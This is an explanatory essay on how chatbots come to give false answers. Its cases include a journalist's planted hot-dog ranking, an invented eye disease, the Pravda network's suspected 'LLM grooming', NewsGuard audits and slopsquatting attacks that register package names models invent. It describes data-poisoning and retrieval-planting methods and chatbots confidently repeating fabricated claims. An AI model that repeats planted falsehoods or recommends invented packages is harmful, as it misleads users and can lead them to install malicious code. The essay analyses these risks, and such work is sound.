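The wording of a question can lead a chatbot to give a false answer even when nobody intends to mislead it. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a study in which researchers wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. Chatbots often repeated the term and confidently explained it. A one-line warning in the prompt greatly reduced such answers. The false term came from the prompt, not from training data or a web page, so a search for the source of a false answer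 should include the user's message.

A study in *Nature*, described by NPR, also found that models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control over Chinese-language media. If an answer changes with the language, the user learns something about the training text, but not whether anyone wrote it for chatbots to learn from.

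A chatbot's own links don't reliably show where its answer came from. According to another study that NPR mentions, the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

Some false answers have no source but aren't random guesses. On 4 August 2026, Gemini gave Full Fact a figure of 12,210 for the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. The fact checkers worked out that it had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July without also subtracting those on 1 August. The figure 12,210 need not appear on any page, and a model that repeats the error would give the same answer.

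The comparison between models also has limits. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters made the same error every time. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of them. We would expect more overlap if most firm errors came from misconceptions that are common on the web. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open. The Llama model is larger and knows more, which may explain part of the result, but the result also suggests that many firm errors arise in one model's training and aren't widely copied. The worked example may therefore overstate how much copying contributes.

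The low overlap makes other models useful as checkers. Tan and colleagues trained a small program to spot errors from a model's internal activity, then added the activity of a second model processing the same answer. This raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 on self-consistent errors from a question set the program had not trained on. Few users have access to this internal activity, but asking a second chatbot takes little effort.

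### One web page and a hot dog championship

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

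The timing suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page from the web, although Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, classifies this as training-data poisoning. A day is far too short for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release the result. dev.ua also reports that Germain targeted answers for which the chatbot searches the web. Nothing in the episode suggests that the ranking was in any model's training data. The answer was still a planted falsehood, because Germain published the page so that chatbots would repeat it.

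The subject also made the answer easy to plant. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody was searching for the topic, so a single page could dominate it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival ranking with herself on top, the chatbot still named Germain. Germain thinks this was because other pages had mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. Later that month, a reader of Schneier's blog got an answer from Grok that still named Germain as champion but called his article deliberately fake. An answer that changes so soon after new pages appear is a good sign that the chatbot is retrieving them.

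Commercial versions are harder to classify. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT, when asked about the best product of some kind, cited a blog post by a company that ranked itself first in about 44 per cent of cases. A false claim taken from such a post is a copied error if the company wrote the post for customers and planted if it wrote the post for chatbots, but the company might well have had both in mind.

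### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been peer-reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says that the name of the preprints' lead author translates as "the Lying Loser", and that her team wrote in the text that the whole paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

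Chatbots nevertheless came to present the disease as real. When she described the symptoms, they first named ordinary conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the test to show how text gets into training data through Common Crawl, the public web archive, and she attributes the result to that route. But she describes no comparison with search switched off, and she also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet. The pages had been online long enough for later models to train on them, but a chatbot could just as well have looked them up, so the route remains unknown.

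The odd name also makes the case easier to diagnose. Two models might independently make up the same birthday, but a model is very unlikely to coin "bixonimania" and give it the same symptoms unless it has processed text containing the word. A distinctive detail like this rules out fabrication far better than repetition does, but it can't show whether the answer was planted or copied from someone's mistake. For example, a peer-reviewed paper later cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, and a chatbot that took the disease from that paper would be copying an honest mistake.

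### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian propaganda websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to plant falsehoods in chatbots on a large scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites write nothing original and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit group, argued that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic its researchers called "LLM grooming". Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes LLM grooming only as the network's "potential intent".

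A month later NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. A press report in the AI Incident Database also quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 were now part of the output of Western AI systems. The network published that many articles, but the figure doesn't show how many of them any developer trained on or any chatbot retrieved.

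In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test with 13 questions. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each question four times in both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) linked to Pravda sites. Only 4 answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

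Alyukov and colleagues attribute these links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Five of their questions mirrored very specific claims from Pravda stories, such as details about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and these produced 20 of the 34 links. NewsGuard's questions, also highly specific, produced the other 14. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links for many kinds of question. They conclude that the chatbots used poor sources because they found no good ones.

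This is good evidence that an ordinary user would rarely have met Pravda content at the time, but weaker evidence against planting. An attacker who wanted chatbots to find its pages would have good reason to choose subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern of links. Lawfare describes disinformation that exploits such gaps, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research that found hostile states may be targeting them. A data void can explain why a chatbot used a page even if somebody published that page in the hope that a chatbot would use it. The test was also small, with only three of its 13 questions about widely debunked claims, and nearly all the links came from Copilot.

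A link to a Pravda site shows that the chatbot retrieved the page, but not whether the model was trained on it. A model could also learn a Pravda claim in training and repeat it without a link. None of these studies inspected a chatbot's training data, so the claim that Pravda articles have poisoned it remains a suspicion. Researchers could at least count Pravda pages in open training datasets such as Dolma 3, but even a high count wouldn't show whether the pages had changed any answers.

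### What NewsGuard's audits measure

NewsGuard also regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news. In August 2025 the average was about 35 per cent. Euronews (2025) reports rates of 10 per cent for Claude and 40 per cent for ChatGPT, and says Perplexity's rate rose from zero to 46 per cent within a year. The Decoder reports that chatbots had also stopped declining to answer, which would raise the rate even if nobody had planted anything new. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the January rate at more than 28 per cent, based on testing 11 chatbots on 10 false claims.

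These audits count false answers but don't establish where they came from. Many of the claims began as attempts to deceive people, and a chatbot that picks one up from a news site is copying an error.

The July 2026 test with NPR gives better evidence of how falsehoods reach chatbots' answers, because all the falsehoods it used were recent. Six chatbots, all able to search the web, answered a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. On average, they debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, and their other answers were muddled or false.

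All six chatbots rejected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June. A claim from June is very unlikely to have been in the training data of a chatbot on sale in mid-July, so any information about it must have come from retrieval. For the claims from December, it is less certain whether the information came from retrieval or training data.

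The pages that a search finds seem to affect a chatbot's accuracy. When Claude failed to debunk a claim, its answer cited state-aligned sites more often than when it succeeded. NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that chatbots are less accurate when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve answers once they enter the training data, which is also how planted text can reach a model.

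An answer that cites state media is not necessarily planted, or even false. State-controlled outlets write mostly for human readers, and some of what they publish is true. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that chatbots cited such outlets in 35 per cent of their answers about foreign policy in a test by the company Forum AI.

### Answers before and after a fact check

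Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, such as AI-generated images. In August it reported that several had answered with misinformation. The report doesn't show how often chatbots make such errors. Most of this material was presumably meant to fool people on social media rather than chatbots, so the wrong answers were copied errors unless the chatbot had misread a good source.

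Full Fact asked chatbots about the claims before and after publishing its own articles on them, and got false answers both times. A chatbot that was still wrong after publication may have failed to find the article, or may have relied on something it learned in training. Only comparing its answers with search on and off could help separate these explanations.

### Registering the names that models make up

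In the cases so far, somebody published a falsehood and a chatbot repeated it. Attackers can also wait for a model to make something up and then create it. Programmers install ready-made software, called packages, by name from public indexes. Almost anyone can register an unused name on these indexes, so if models often recommend a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register its name and upload malicious code under it.

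Nesbitt (2025) recalls in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that the name for this attack, slopsquatting, came out of a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025 about how an index's records of failed requests could reveal which invented names were worth registering. The security researcher Bar Lanyado had documented the attack in 2023 and later registered an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept inventing. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, according to dsebastien. Some of these downloads may not have come from a chatbot's advice, because the name is also the command for a real tool and people could have guessed it.

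Invented package names are plausible because models assemble them from real ones. According to dsebastien, 38 per cent of invented names combined existing packages, as in "express-mongoose". The invented name "react-codeshift" seems to blend the tools jscodeshift and react-codemod. The security company Aikido thinks that an AI made it up while writing instructions for coding agents, and that nobody checked it. Other programmers copied the instructions until the name was in 237 code repositories. The researcher Charlie Eriksen registered it in January 2026, before any attacker did, and agents kept trying to install it every day.

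Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) describes a malicious package called unused-imports, which models recommend in place of the legitimate eslint-plugin-unused-imports. The malicious package still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, although the package index had already blocked it.

This attack doesn't require planted text in the training data, and the chatbot doesn't have to retrieve anything. The model makes up the package name, and the harmful code arrives only when a person or an agent installs the package. The react-codeshift instructions show how the origin of the error can change later. If a developer trains a new model on those 237 repositories, that model may recommend the package because it saw the name in its training data, so it would be copying the error instead of making it up.

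Once an attacker has registered the package name, a check that the package exists will succeed, so the programmer has to look at who published it, when, and whether the real project's site links to it.
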